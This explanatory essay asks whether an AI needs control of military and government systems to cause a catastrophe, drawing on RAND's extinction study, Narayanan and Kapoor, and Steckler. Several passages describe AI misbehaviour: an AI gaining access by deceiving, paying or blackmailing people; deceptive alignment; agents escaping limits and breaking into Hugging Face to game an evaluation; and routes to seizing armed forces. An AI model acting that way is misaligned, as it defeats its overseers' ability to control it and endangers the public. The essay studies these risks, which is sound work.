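# Does an AI Need Control of Military and Government Systems to Cause a Catastrophe?

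## What the claim says and what it could mean

Many people who study artificial intelligence (AI) think it could contribute to a disaster on the scale of a world war or a pandemic, and some think it could cause human extinction. A common reply is that software does that much damage only when people give it something powerful to run. On this view, the worst AI can do is give bad answers, as long as it stays out of weapons, ministries and the power grid. People often shorten this to "we simply won't connect it to the weapons". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online, has advised, "don't give computers the capability to launch devastating weapons". The group wrote that people are the ones who give AI control of weaponry and military response, and added, "We could just not."

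The short form makes a causal claim and a forecast. The causal claim is that an AI without control of military or government systems cannot cause a catastrophe, and the forecast is that armed forces and governments will not give an AI that control. A general might believe that an unconnected AI is harmless and still expect every rival army to connect one within five years. Someone else might trust the generals to hold back but worry about an AI that breaks in. The slogan is reassuring only if both parts are true. EFF was advising people to hold back, which is not evidence that they will.

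### Necessary, sufficient, or only more likely

A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never happens without it, as a petrol car never runs without petrol. A condition is sufficient if the outcome always follows. Leaving an ice cube on a hot stove is sufficient to melt it but not necessary, since a warm hand would also melt it. Many conditions are neither but still matter. Ice on the road makes a crash more likely, but drivers also crash on dry roads, and most drives on icy roads don't end in a crash.

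Probability notation makes the differences exact. Let C stand for a catastrophe that involves AI, let I stand for integration (the connection of AI to the organisations in question), and read the upright bar as "given":

- Integration is necessary if P(C | not I) = 0.
- Integration is sufficient if P(C | I) = 1.
- Integration raises the odds if P(C | I) > P(C | not I).

Hardly anyone thinks integration is sufficient for catastrophe. Armed forces already use AI for medicine, logistics and target tracking, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes, and no global catastrophe has followed. The slogan depends on integration being necessary. A single credible route to catastrophe without integration would refute that, and examples of connected systems going wrong don't confirm it, however many there are. Showing that integration raises the probability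 of catastrophe gives governments a good reason for restraint. But it doesn't show that the probability without integration, P(C | not I), is close to zero, as it would need to be to justify not worrying.

Going through possible disasters one at a time also cannot establish that an AI would need control of military and government systems to cause a catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how insurers and regulators might quantify AI risk, sorts catastrophic events into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. It contrasts AI with medicine, where a regulator who fears that a new drug will harm the liver knows what liver damage looks like and only has to estimate how often it will occur. With AI, the list of harms is itself incomplete. Anyone defending the claim therefore needs a general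 argument, for instance that all large-scale physical harm has to pass through some system that people guard. The incomplete list does not refute the claim either, since the possibility of an unimagined route does not show that one exists.

### What counts as integration

Integration means connecting an AI system to an organisation's data, tools or equipment so that its output affects what the organisation does. For example, an army integrates a model when it gives the model a login to its spare-parts inventory and uses the model's forecasts to decide which depot gets the engines. A soldier who asks a public chatbot running the same model to draft a wedding toast has not integrated it into the army.

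Control comes in degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, lists three features of an AI's surroundings that affect the risk of people losing control of it. Criticality is the importance of the systems it interacts with. Access is the set of channels through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection or outside software tools. Permissions are its authorisations to take particular actions, such as running code or moving money. An AI can rank high on one feature and low on another. One that orders a canteen's vegetables may have complete freedom to spend, but the worst it could do is order far too much food. One that summarises radar tracks for an air-defence crew may have no permission to act, yet a mistake in its summary could kill people.

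The radar example depends on a distinction between direct and indirect channels of influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) says that an AI needs some channel to have any effect outside its own computer. The channel may be direct, as when the AI operates a software tool or a machine, or indirect, as when a person reads its output and acts on it. The paper gives the example of an AI that can read a database but not write to it. The AI can't alter a record itself, but staff may still alter records because of what it told them, or pass its output on to a program with wider permissions.

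How interesting the claim is depends on what "integration" covers. If every person who acts on an AI's output counts as integration, the claim is close to a truism, because an output that reaches nobody and nothing has no effect. If only direct channels count, the claim is bold, and some obvious worries fall outside it. One of them concerns AI that is used throughout nuclear command and control (the people, procedures and equipment through which a military collects information, decides and issues orders) but does not control any missiles. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that such AI may give leaders false confidence in the information in front of them.

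The definition above takes a middle course by counting an AI's advice once the organisation has connected the AI to its systems. It does not count a forged telephone call from outside, which leaves a gap in the slogan. EFF itself wants safeguards to stop anyone using AI to imitate a launch order, and such an imitation could fool an army that had never connected an AI to anything.

### Four levels of authority

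An integrated AI may have more or less authority, and people arguing about "control" often shift between levels of it. Suppose a defence ministry uses an AI to handle its suppliers' invoices. At the first level, the AI advises. It marks each invoice as genuine or doubtful, and a clerk decides whether to pay. At the second, it acts after a person approves. It fills in the payment, and the money leaves when the clerk clicks a button. At the third, it acts unless a person intervenes, so payments go out at five o'clock every day except those a clerk has stopped. At the fourth, no person can intervene in time, because the AI pays within a fraction of a second and the bank cannot call the money back.

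The level on paper may differ from the level in practice. A clerk who has six hundred payments to approve before lunch will approve them without properly reviewing each one. Sienicki and Sienicki list adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse as what a reviewer needs for approval to be meaningful. Without these, the AI effectively decides whom the ministry pays, even though a clerk approves each payment. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish the authority an organisation has formally delegated to a system from what the system can technically do. The ministry's rules may limit the AI to small sums while its login lets it send any amount, in which case the limit works only if something enforces it.

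The assurance that a human will approve every payment is different from the assurance that the AI has no control over payments, though people tend to offer the first as proof of the second.

### Granted and taken access

Access is granted when a system's owners deliberately give it to an AI. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how outsiders might detect AI systems slipping out of control, describes a hypothetical case in which this goes badly. A defence ministry buys an AI to run its supply chains and, under economic and political pressure, gives it access to the inventory databases, procurement system, transport network and budget tools after little testing. The AI optimises hard for efficiency, starts rerouting supplies based on its own assessment of threats, and answers questions well enough to satisfy whoever is asking. After six months, nobody can easily override it without disrupting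 operations. When a real shortage comes, the forward positions run out of supplies.

An AI takes access when it obtains it without the owners' permission, by breaking in or by deceiving or paying people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone, describe this possibility on the book's website, in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* They write that an AI that can reach users or the internet could pay people for help, blackmail them, trick them or just ask, and that it could do from its computer whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from theirs. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who kept running their empires from prison.

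The strength of the claim depends on which kind of access counts. If it means that an AI can't cause a catastrophe without gaining access somehow, it is modest, like saying that a thief can't steal the silver without getting into the house, which nobody will dispute. If it means that an AI can't cause a catastrophe unless the owners grant access, it is much stronger, like saying that a thief can't steal the silver unless the family opens the door. That is a strong claim about the locks, the windows and how easily the family can be fooled. The slogan depends on this stronger version, because a decision not to connect an AI governs only the access that people grant.

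Researchers who do call access necessary tend to mean the modest version of the claim. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines a "state of vulnerability" that must exist before control of AI can be lost. Society enters it when highly advanced systems have acquired, or could independently acquire, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. A government that refused to connect AI to any of its systems would address the first possibility but not the second.

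The two kinds can also mix. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how a small group might use AI to seize power, includes the possibility that AI with strong hacking abilities could capture robots and autonomous systems that the state's military had already deployed. The group would have taken its access, but only because the military had already given those machines authority. What owners are willing to grant may also change with circumstances. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, a paper of August 2026, hypothesizes that smaller wars make decision-makers more willing to give AI risky permissions, because speed and autonomy look more valuable under threat. It adds that both steps of this argument still need empirical testing.

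### Which catastrophe, and from what cause

A global catastrophe harms a large part of humanity without killing everyone. Extinction is the death of every human being. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will, possibly without killing anyone.

People often quote evidence about one of these outcomes as though it settled another. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, explains that his team set aside global catastrophe and societal collapse and studied only human extinction. They concluded that to cause it, an AI would need control of key physical systems, among other things. That finding may well not apply to a disaster that kills a billion people. One outcome can also follow another. Existential Risk Observatory's reply to Vermeer, *Yes RAND, AI could really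 cause human extinction*, argues that an AI that had gained control would be in no hurry, so extinction could come long after the takeover.

Takeover is also a narrower idea than loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that people can lose that ability through disruption alone. For example, a country whose automated payments and food deliveries all failed would lose a lot of control without any machine gaining it.

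An AI catastrophe could result from misalignment, misuse or error. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Misuse doesn't require misalignment, since the AI does what its user asks and the user means harm. In the case of error, a system malfunctions or people misread it, and neither the AI nor any person was aiming at the result. Competition between firms or states can contribute to any of these, because it tempts them to test their systems less and connect them sooner.

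Integration here means a connection that the owners made. The table marks where it looks necessary at first sight and where people dispute whether it is.

| | Misaligned AI | Human misuse | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | Disputed: the AI might take its access | Does not look necessary: the user can act on the AI's advice | Looks necessary; disputed if the error lies in advice from an unconnected AI |
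| Extinction | Disputed: the AI would need control of physical systems, but perhaps not as a gift | Disputed: a user might start a disaster unaided and be unable to finish it | Looks necessary, if an accident could kill everyone at all |
| AI takeover | Disputed, and the centre of the quarrel | Disputed: a user might release an AI with instructions to seize power | Looks necessary: institutions must first delegate the decisions they lose |

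The claim fits misuse poorly. Carpenter and colleagues describe a terrorist who uses an AI to choose a poison, then makes and spreads it by hand. Their example is limited to one city's subway, far short of a global catastrophe, but they also consider the same kind of attack on a much larger scale. At either scale, the AI doesn't operate any systems. The person supplies the intent and the laboratory, and a government that kept AI out of all its systems would be no safer from the attack. The claim seems more plausible for error, since a faulty system that runs nothing and that nobody consults cannot do much harm.

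### The positions

Vermeer's team treats control of physical systems as a requirement for extinction and leaves open how an AI would get it. Others expect institutions to keep control of important decisions. According to the AI Frontiers commentary, no political leader would surrender a nuclear launch decision to a machine. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, summarises their view as being that control rests mainly with people and organisations. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a capable enough AI would not need anyone's permission.

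Others expect a handover, in which institutions move decisions from people to AI until they can no longer easily take them back. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations* that police forces and armies will have to depend on AI to defend themselves against other people's AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI in critical military systems within a few years. In a passage that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he answers the slogan by asking, "remember when everyone was saying we wouldn't connect AI to the internet?"

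Another group sets takeover aside and worries that leaders will act on bad information, or that supply systems will fail the troops who rely on them. Across all of these positions, people disagree about whether control of computers, and of the people and robots directed through them, amounts to power over the physical world.

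## What RAND found an AI would need to cause human extinction

Vermeer's finding that an AI would need control of key physical systems comes from *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report he published at RAND in May 2025 with Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Lathrop had worked on the AI part of RAND's 2024 assessment of global catastrophic risks, and Moon had worked on the nuclear war part.

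Vermeer writes in Scientific American that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent, and that his team doubted such figures were much use to policymakers. So the team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread to be wiped out by any tool an AI might use. The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried, and left aside whether it would want to.

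This design addresses a common complaint about predictions of doom. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof. RAND's hypothesis can be disproved, but the word "conclusively" makes that hard. Any scenario about an AI more capable than today's contains guesses, and a sceptic can always say that they make it inconclusive. The hypothesis could therefore go unrefuted even if the risk were substantial.

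### Warheads, disease and gases

The team tested the hypothesis on nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate.

Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch all of them, it would most likely not kill everyone. The fires would throw up less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. RAND found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction", according to its report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

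That verdict also rests on a second reason. According to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), RAND's researchers thought that AI could not cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present", because command and control has strict safeguards, but that this could change. This reason is less durable because a government can weaken its safeguards quickly, while the limit on ash stays the same whoever launches the weapons. Existential Risk Observatory points out that the researchers treated two of their three routes to nuclear use as serious risks, and called them less than existential only because one nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

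For disease, the argument is mostly arithmetic. Suppose an illness infected everyone and killed 99.99 percent of them. With a world population of 8.3 billion, the number of survivors would be

8,300,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 8,300,000,000 × 0.0001 = 830,000.

Vermeer thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 alive, an engineered pathogen would have to reach everyone and kill more than 99.99994 percent of them. The RAND team judged that such a pathogen could probably kill nearly everyone it infected. The larger obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to kill them another way. The team could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out.

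Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, Vermeer writes, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, some of which last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The RAND researchers conceded that this was "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in bringing it about.

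The hypothesis held up well against nuclear war but not against the other two. Some readers have taken more comfort from the study than its results justify. A Los Angeles Times columnist writes in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that the researchers said extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but thought they probably should be. That fits the nuclear case, but not a scenario that the researchers called a true extinction threat, even if they couldn't say what part AI would play in it.

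RAND acknowledges that judging each method separately also has a drawback. A capable attacker might combine methods so that one reaches people another missed. A collapsed society would also be more exposed to the next natural disaster, so humanity could die out some time after the attack ended.

### The four requirements

RAND used its three scenarios to identify four things an AI would need to cause human extinction, and concluded that an attempt would fail if any one was missing.

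An AI would first need the aim of causing extinction. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, because each involves overcoming major constraints, and a system with some other purpose would have no reason to keep going once society had collapsed. This requirement is the hardest to reconcile with the usual worry about misaligned AI, in which people die because they are in the way. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that catastrophic behaviour does not imply malevolent intention. The two positions are close, though, because an AI that decided to remove all humans to protect some unrelated project would still have extinction as an aim, if only as a means to something else. RAND excludes extinction as a side effect that no human or machine was working towards. A person could also supply the aim by instructing the AI to cause extinction.

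The AI would also need to control the machinery its attack depends on. In Scientific American, Vermeer gives nuclear launch systems and chemical plants as examples.

An AI would also need to persuade or deceive people, to get their help with work it could not do itself and to keep them from noticing the project and stopping it. How much human help it would need is disputed. Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, told Scripps News that a much more capable AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares suggested that an AI might do the work in an automated laboratory, in which case hiding the work from people would matter more than getting their help. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thought the work was so delicate that most attempts would fail, whoever made them.

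Finally, an AI would need to keep running without human maintainers, because a disaster big enough to threaten the species would also kill the people who run the power stations and data centres. RAND concluded that the infrastructure AI relies on would almost certainly shut down before the last communities were gone. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sets out the reasoning on each side of the debate about AI risk, includes a very similar argument from an optimistic speaker, who holds that AI would die out with civilisation and some humans would survive.

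This last requirement, survival without maintainers, seems weakest in the scenario that most worried the RAND researchers, because a long-lived gas goes on heating the planet whether or not the AI that arranged its release is still running. The Sociable reports that the AI would need at least three capabilities in the gas scenario: having extinction as its objective, organising large-scale manufacturing, and concealing it. That list doesn't include survival without maintainers. Vermeer nonetheless presents all four requirements as general, arguing that somebody would have to follow up after society began to collapse.

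If all four really are necessary, the chance of extinction by this route cannot be higher than the chance of the least likely one:

P(extinction) ≤ the smallest of P(aim), P(control), P(deception), P(survival).

Defenders can therefore choose which of the four to concentrate on, since reliably preventing any one would be enough. Multiplying the probabilities of the four gives the chance of an AI having them all only if they are independent, and they may not be. An AI able to deceive people for years could use the same skill to obtain control of a factory, or to have people build the robots that would later maintain it. If each had a made-up probability of one in ten, the chance of having all four would be one in ten thousand if they were independent, but close to one in ten if having one made the rest nearly certain.

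### What carries over to lesser catastrophes

The illness in RAND's calculation would kill more than 8.29 billion people and still not meet the team's definition of extinction. That definition is reasonable for studying extinction, and Vermeer is open about it, calling an AI-initiated nuclear war "cataclysmic" while explaining that some people would survive it. But it means that RAND's list of requirements doesn't describe what an AI would need to cause a global catastrophe.

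An AI would not need to survive without maintainers to cause a catastrophe short of extinction. It could bring down power grids even if it stopped working a month later. It would not need to aim at extinction either, since a faulty system can do great harm without that aim. It would have to conceal its actions only until the damage was done, not until the last survivor had died. Control of physical systems is harder to do without, but human misuse can substitute for it. At a 2024 RAND event, recorded in RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Jeff Alstott said he feared that bad actors would use technical knowledge that was once rare to bring back smallpox. In that scenario, the AI gives advice and people carry out the attack. Benjamin Boudreaux was more worried about a slow catastrophe in which AI erodes trust and institutions, which he said would not require superintelligence, meaning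 AI far more capable than people.

Losing control of AI has different requirements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists better long-term planning, hiding actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Two of these resemble items on RAND's list, but Axios' list doesn't include the goal of killing everyone or the ability to operate without human engineers.

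Sienicki and Sienicki explain why the lists differ by breaking a path to extinction into steps: a hazardous process, large-scale spread, failed intervention, civilisation-scale catastrophe and failed recovery. Someone arguing that an AI could cause extinction has to defend every step, including the last, in which scattered populations fail to adapt, while an argument for global catastrophe can stop earlier. RAND's most persuasive points, about how many people there are and how widely they are spread, mostly concern the last step.

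People also confuse extinction with catastrophe when they compare RAND's conclusion with probability estimates. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Axios attributes an estimate of 10 to 25 percent to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but that is for a catastrophic outcome, which is a broader category. A reader persuaded by RAND would have reason to doubt Hubinger's estimate but could still accept Amodei's.

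### Granted or taken control

The Sociable quotes the report's second requirement as "the ability to integrate with key cyber-physical systems". These are machines that computers control, such as robots, drones and the controls of a waterworks. An AI could have this ability without the owners' consent, though readers who already believe AI is harmless unless someone connects it may take "integrate" to imply consent. Vermeer's own paraphrase is that the AI would have to "gain control", which includes taking it without permission.

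The three nuclear routes differ in the access they require. In the first, a government grants access by deliberately introducing AI into its launch decisions. In the second, an AI misleads the people who hold launch authority, through slanted messages about an enemy or manipulated technical signals, and the government need not have connected it to anything. In the third, the AI takes access by gaining unauthorised control of nuclear systems at some future time when safeguards are weak. A promise not to connect AI to the launch system addresses only the first route. Preventing the other two depends on security and good judgement.

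RAND's study therefore supports the modest claim that an AI could not cause extinction without somehow getting control of important physical systems. It does not support the stronger claim that owners would have to hand over that control. It also does not show that an AI could take control by itself, because RAND listed what success would require and did not test whether any system could meet those requirements.

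### Criticism and RAND's later work

Existential Risk Observatory replied the month after the report came out. It objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods, and that the researchers were in effect predicting the plans of something much cleverer than themselves. This is a fair objection to any conclusion that extinction is infeasible, but it weakens the four requirements less, because they are general enough to apply to a method nobody has thought of.

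The reply mainly argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940, the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The example somewhat overstates the case, because the German army was already in the country and could occupy it. Still, an AI that had won power in this way would be far better placed to acquire whatever it lacked on RAND's list. It would already control physical systems, and could order people to do what it had previously needed to trick them into doing. So the argument doesn't refute RAND's requirements, but it implies that an AI could meet some of them after taking power. One commenter on the reply defended RAND, saying that its narrow scope was deliberate and that nobody had offered reassurance about nuclear war.

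RAND has since studied AI disasters short of extinction. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior American security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents that controlled robots, drones, and water and power systems. Many participants thought that existing capabilities would not be enough to respond, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely. Because the scenario assumed that spread, the exercise is evidence about how defenders might respond, not about whether an AI could get that far.

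A month later, Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, asked what the United States could do at short notice about such an AI. One option was to destroy the power systems and computers it depends on, using the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated in space. He estimated that strongly affecting a tenth of the Earth's land could take about 150 detonations. Buildings would shield many of the computers, and other nuclear powers might mistake the attack for a first strike. He also examined shutting down the whole internet and releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue one, and concluded that existing tools were unlikely to be reliable. He thought prevention mattered most, because even an AI that still needed human infrastructure could be very hard to remove from it.

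## The case that institutions will not hand over enough control

RAND concluded that an AI could not kill everyone without controlling the machinery its plan relied on, but left open how it would get that control. Some sceptics argue that an AI gains power over important systems when institutions give it that power, and that institutions are too cautious and too slow to give it enough. The two most detailed versions of this argument come from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write about companies and civilian government, and Jake Steckler, a former commander of a US Army attack helicopter company, who writes about armed forces.

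### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed daily life enormously but took decades. Narayanan gave the same timescale in a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, because he sees many bottlenecks between a more capable AI and its effects on the world. He added that existential threats were a valid worry and that he was glad people were researching them.

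Narayanan and Kapoor separate an AI's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A program that could run a railway perfectly has no power over the trains until someone connects it to the signals. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. In their view, the danger is that rising capability gives AI systems more and more power, and that people then lose control. They think those who fear superintelligence have given up on keeping power from capable systems and so focus on giving those systems good aims, whereas they would rather limit the systems' power.

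They also doubt that AI will get far ahead of people who use AI. Machines beat everyone at chess because speed matters there, but it doesn't matter in most work. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and keep control of the overall system. To make this testable, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion forecast matters more here, since an AI that could talk officials into anything would have little trouble getting access to their systems.

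Language models are getting closer to disproving the forecasting prediction. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites work by the Forecasting Research Institute in which the models had already overtaken the median public forecaster, though they still trailed superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, by about 20 percent. The institute projected that the models would match superforecasters by mid-2027. That would not falsify the prediction, which says only that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people. On persuasion, the reply cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, out-argued human debaters most of the time. But people risk very little by changing their minds in a debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticized persuasion tests in which the subjects risked nothing, or at most a £20 bonus.

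A better objection in the same reply is that comparing AI with people who use AI counts every improvement in AI as an improvement in people, so AI can never pull ahead. The person in such a team may still stop contributing anything, as happened in chess by about 2013. The reply adds that AI also overtook people at predicting protein shapes, where speed was not the obstacle.

### Earning authority in stages

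Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument against a reckless handover is that a system has to perform reliably on lesser decisions long before organisations trust it with important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it. A system that misunderstood people so badly would never be put in charge of a factory.

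They support this with the record of about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend. Most of those uses still rely on decades-old statistical methods, partly because complicated models fail in ways that testers miss. The health-software company Epic, for example, sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In real use it missed two thirds of cases. The example also counts against the staged account, because hospitals were relying on the tool before anyone found the flaw.

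Narayanan and Kapoor add a commercial argument, that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". Their best evidence is self-driving cars. Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for its lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Cruise deployed aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had been more careful. The sample is small, since the only other company is Tesla, whose case is unresolved. Narayanan and Kapoor also offer a counterexample. Social media firms spread recommendation algorithms with little regard for the harm people blame on them, and neither the market nor regulators did much about it. They explain the difference partly by how much easier it is to trace a car crash to a company than to trace the harm from an algorithm.

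On that test, many government uses of AI look more like social media than like cars. If an agency's software wrongly turns down one benefit claim in fifty, the harm falls on scattered people who may never learn the cause. A ministry also doesn't go bankrupt for buying bad software. The commercial argument is therefore less reassuring about governments than about companies, and this is a serious limit because the claim is largely about governments.

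Their idea of human control also leaves room for a great deal of AI integration. They reject having a person approve every action because they think the person ends up approving actions without real scrutiny, or the organisation loses out to a less careful rival. They prefer audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-outs, reversible actions, and limiting each system to the access its task requires. Most of these measures would suit an AI that acts unless a person intervenes. They expect AI to do a large share of the work under human supervision, and they predict that supervision will become a growing part of most jobs.

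They exclude military AI from their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics that need separate treatment. Their confidence that organisations will keep control therefore doesn't show that armies will.

### A system that behaves well until it has power

Staged trust could fail if a system behaves well through every trial to gain more power, then turns harmful once it has enough. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". Developers already test for deception and can examine a model's internal workings. Better AI is more capable of deception, but it also gives developers better tools for catching it. A deceptive system that went undetected would still face whatever financial controls, safety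 rules and security measures were in place.

This argument relies heavily on testing systems before giving them more control. Small tests expose incompetent systems, but a deceptive system passes them on purpose. Each promotion is therefore evidence of good aims only if the testers would have noticed bad ones. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls this confidence hubris, arguing that models become harder to understand as they improve and that organisations give them access regardless.

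The surrounding controls are a stronger defence because they do not depend on anyone detecting deception. If a bank caps an AI's transfers at £500, the cap limits mistakes and theft equally well. But the protection lasts only if the bank keeps the cap, even after the AI has handled payments perfectly for three years and removing it would save staff time.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside the limits their developers had set. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In response, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revised some of their views in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They write that they had been "too confident that companies would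 take basic control precautions", had paid too little attention to what can go wrong while developers are still building and testing a model, and had underestimated how fast abilities might improve in particular fields such as hacking.

These concessions weaken the staged account in two ways. The agents did their damage before any customer had given them even a minor job, so there was no early stage in which they could fail harmlessly. OpenAI also neglected precautions even though it presumably understood its agents better than any customer would, so a transport ministry might not do better.

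Kapoor and Narayanan think their framework still holds after the Hugging Face break-in. They say that known methods of control would have prevented it, and that the agents' behaviour was discovered when the agents were far from able to cause serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. The public reaction was fierce. This fits their prediction that dangers would appear on a small scale first, giving society time to respond. It is real evidence for their view, although agents that covered their tracks well would be missing from the record. They now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they call for defences against particular risks, including military AI.

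### Steckler's three routes to armed force

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026), published at the end of October 2026, addresses the military question that Narayanan and Kapoor had left out. Steckler, a research scholar at the AI governance organization GovAI and a former army aviation officer, was responding to accounts such as Ajeya Cotra's, in which armed forces come to depend on AI that rogue agents already control. He grants for the sake of argument that an AI might want to seize power by force. He argues that it would still have to be able to defeat or deter armies, and that people would have to be careless enough to let it. He sees three ways it might try, alone or in combination.

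The first is to capture existing weapons, which in these stories are usually drones and other autonomous systems that an army has handed over to AI. Steckler replies that the United States has over 2 million troops, and roughly 750 bases abroad in about 80 countries and territories. Its forces operate thousands of combat aircraft, hundreds of warships, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces, and millions of small arms. Most of this equipment is human-operated, guarded and offline. As one company commander among hundreds, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of it. He says that a swarm of AI agents with total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none of what he was responsible for.

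Even the drones that armies describe as AI-enabled mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI, built for one task. Somebody has to switch on a small drone before it flies, and a crew has to load a large attack drone onto its catapult. An AI could take over an army only after the army had replaced much of its equipment with machines that don't yet exist, and armies change slowly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns had made horse cavalry obsolete. The Pentagon used 8-inch floppy disks in nuclear command and control until 2019. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists eight bottlenecks that slow the US military's adoption of AI.

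The inventory is good evidence about a sudden attack on today's American forces. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI could stop those forces from fighting, which Steckler counts as part of the same route. A helicopter with no internet connection still needs fuel and spare parts, and software may schedule their delivery. His figures also cover one very large and well-equipped army. A smaller country at war might automate much faster.

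The second route is for an AI to build its own arsenal, either in factories it has built or captured or by persuading enough people to manufacture the weapons. Steckler's general objection is especially strong here, because clearing the physical bottlenecks would take a long time while the world grew more alert. Making enough weapons to beat an army would also require materials, machine tools and testing that suppliers or intelligence agencies might notice.

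Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, sceptics of apocalyptic claims who made their careers in environmental debates, criticise RAND's findings by asking why an AI that could secretly commandeer enough industry to overheat the planet could not also make more warheads. Their question also works against Steckler. If an AI could hide industry on that scale, a secret arsenal becomes more plausible. If it could not, the overheating scenario that most worried RAND looks much weaker.

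The third route is to get armies to stand down. An AI might threaten, extort or coax political or military leaders into ordering their forces not to fight, or gain control of something so dangerous, such as the American nuclear arsenal, that nobody would dare resist. Capturing the arsenal would involve the same difficulties as the first route. If the AI worked through leaders instead, it would have to succeed with them and then with the people who receive their orders. Today's armies have some protection against this. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, explains that militaries expect officers and soldiers to use independent judgement in very narrow circumstances, so that no single illegal order, hack or mistake can cause a catastrophe.

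### Replies about the pace of change

That protection lasts only while people remain in the chain of command. Torges, who works at Forethought, warns that control could become concentrated at a single point at the top as autonomous systems replace soldiers and their officers. In the extreme case, one hack, one insider planning a coup or one misaligned system could take control of a decisive share of the force. He was not replying to Steckler, but his argument identifies a weakness in Steckler's inventory. Two million troops are an obstacle to an AI because they are people, so an army that replaced most of them would itself remove the obstacle.

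Torges also gives the sceptics some support. Commanders have good reasons to authenticate orders and to limit how much of the force any one system can reach, because both measures protect their own control. They are more likely to resist safeguards that would limit their own power.

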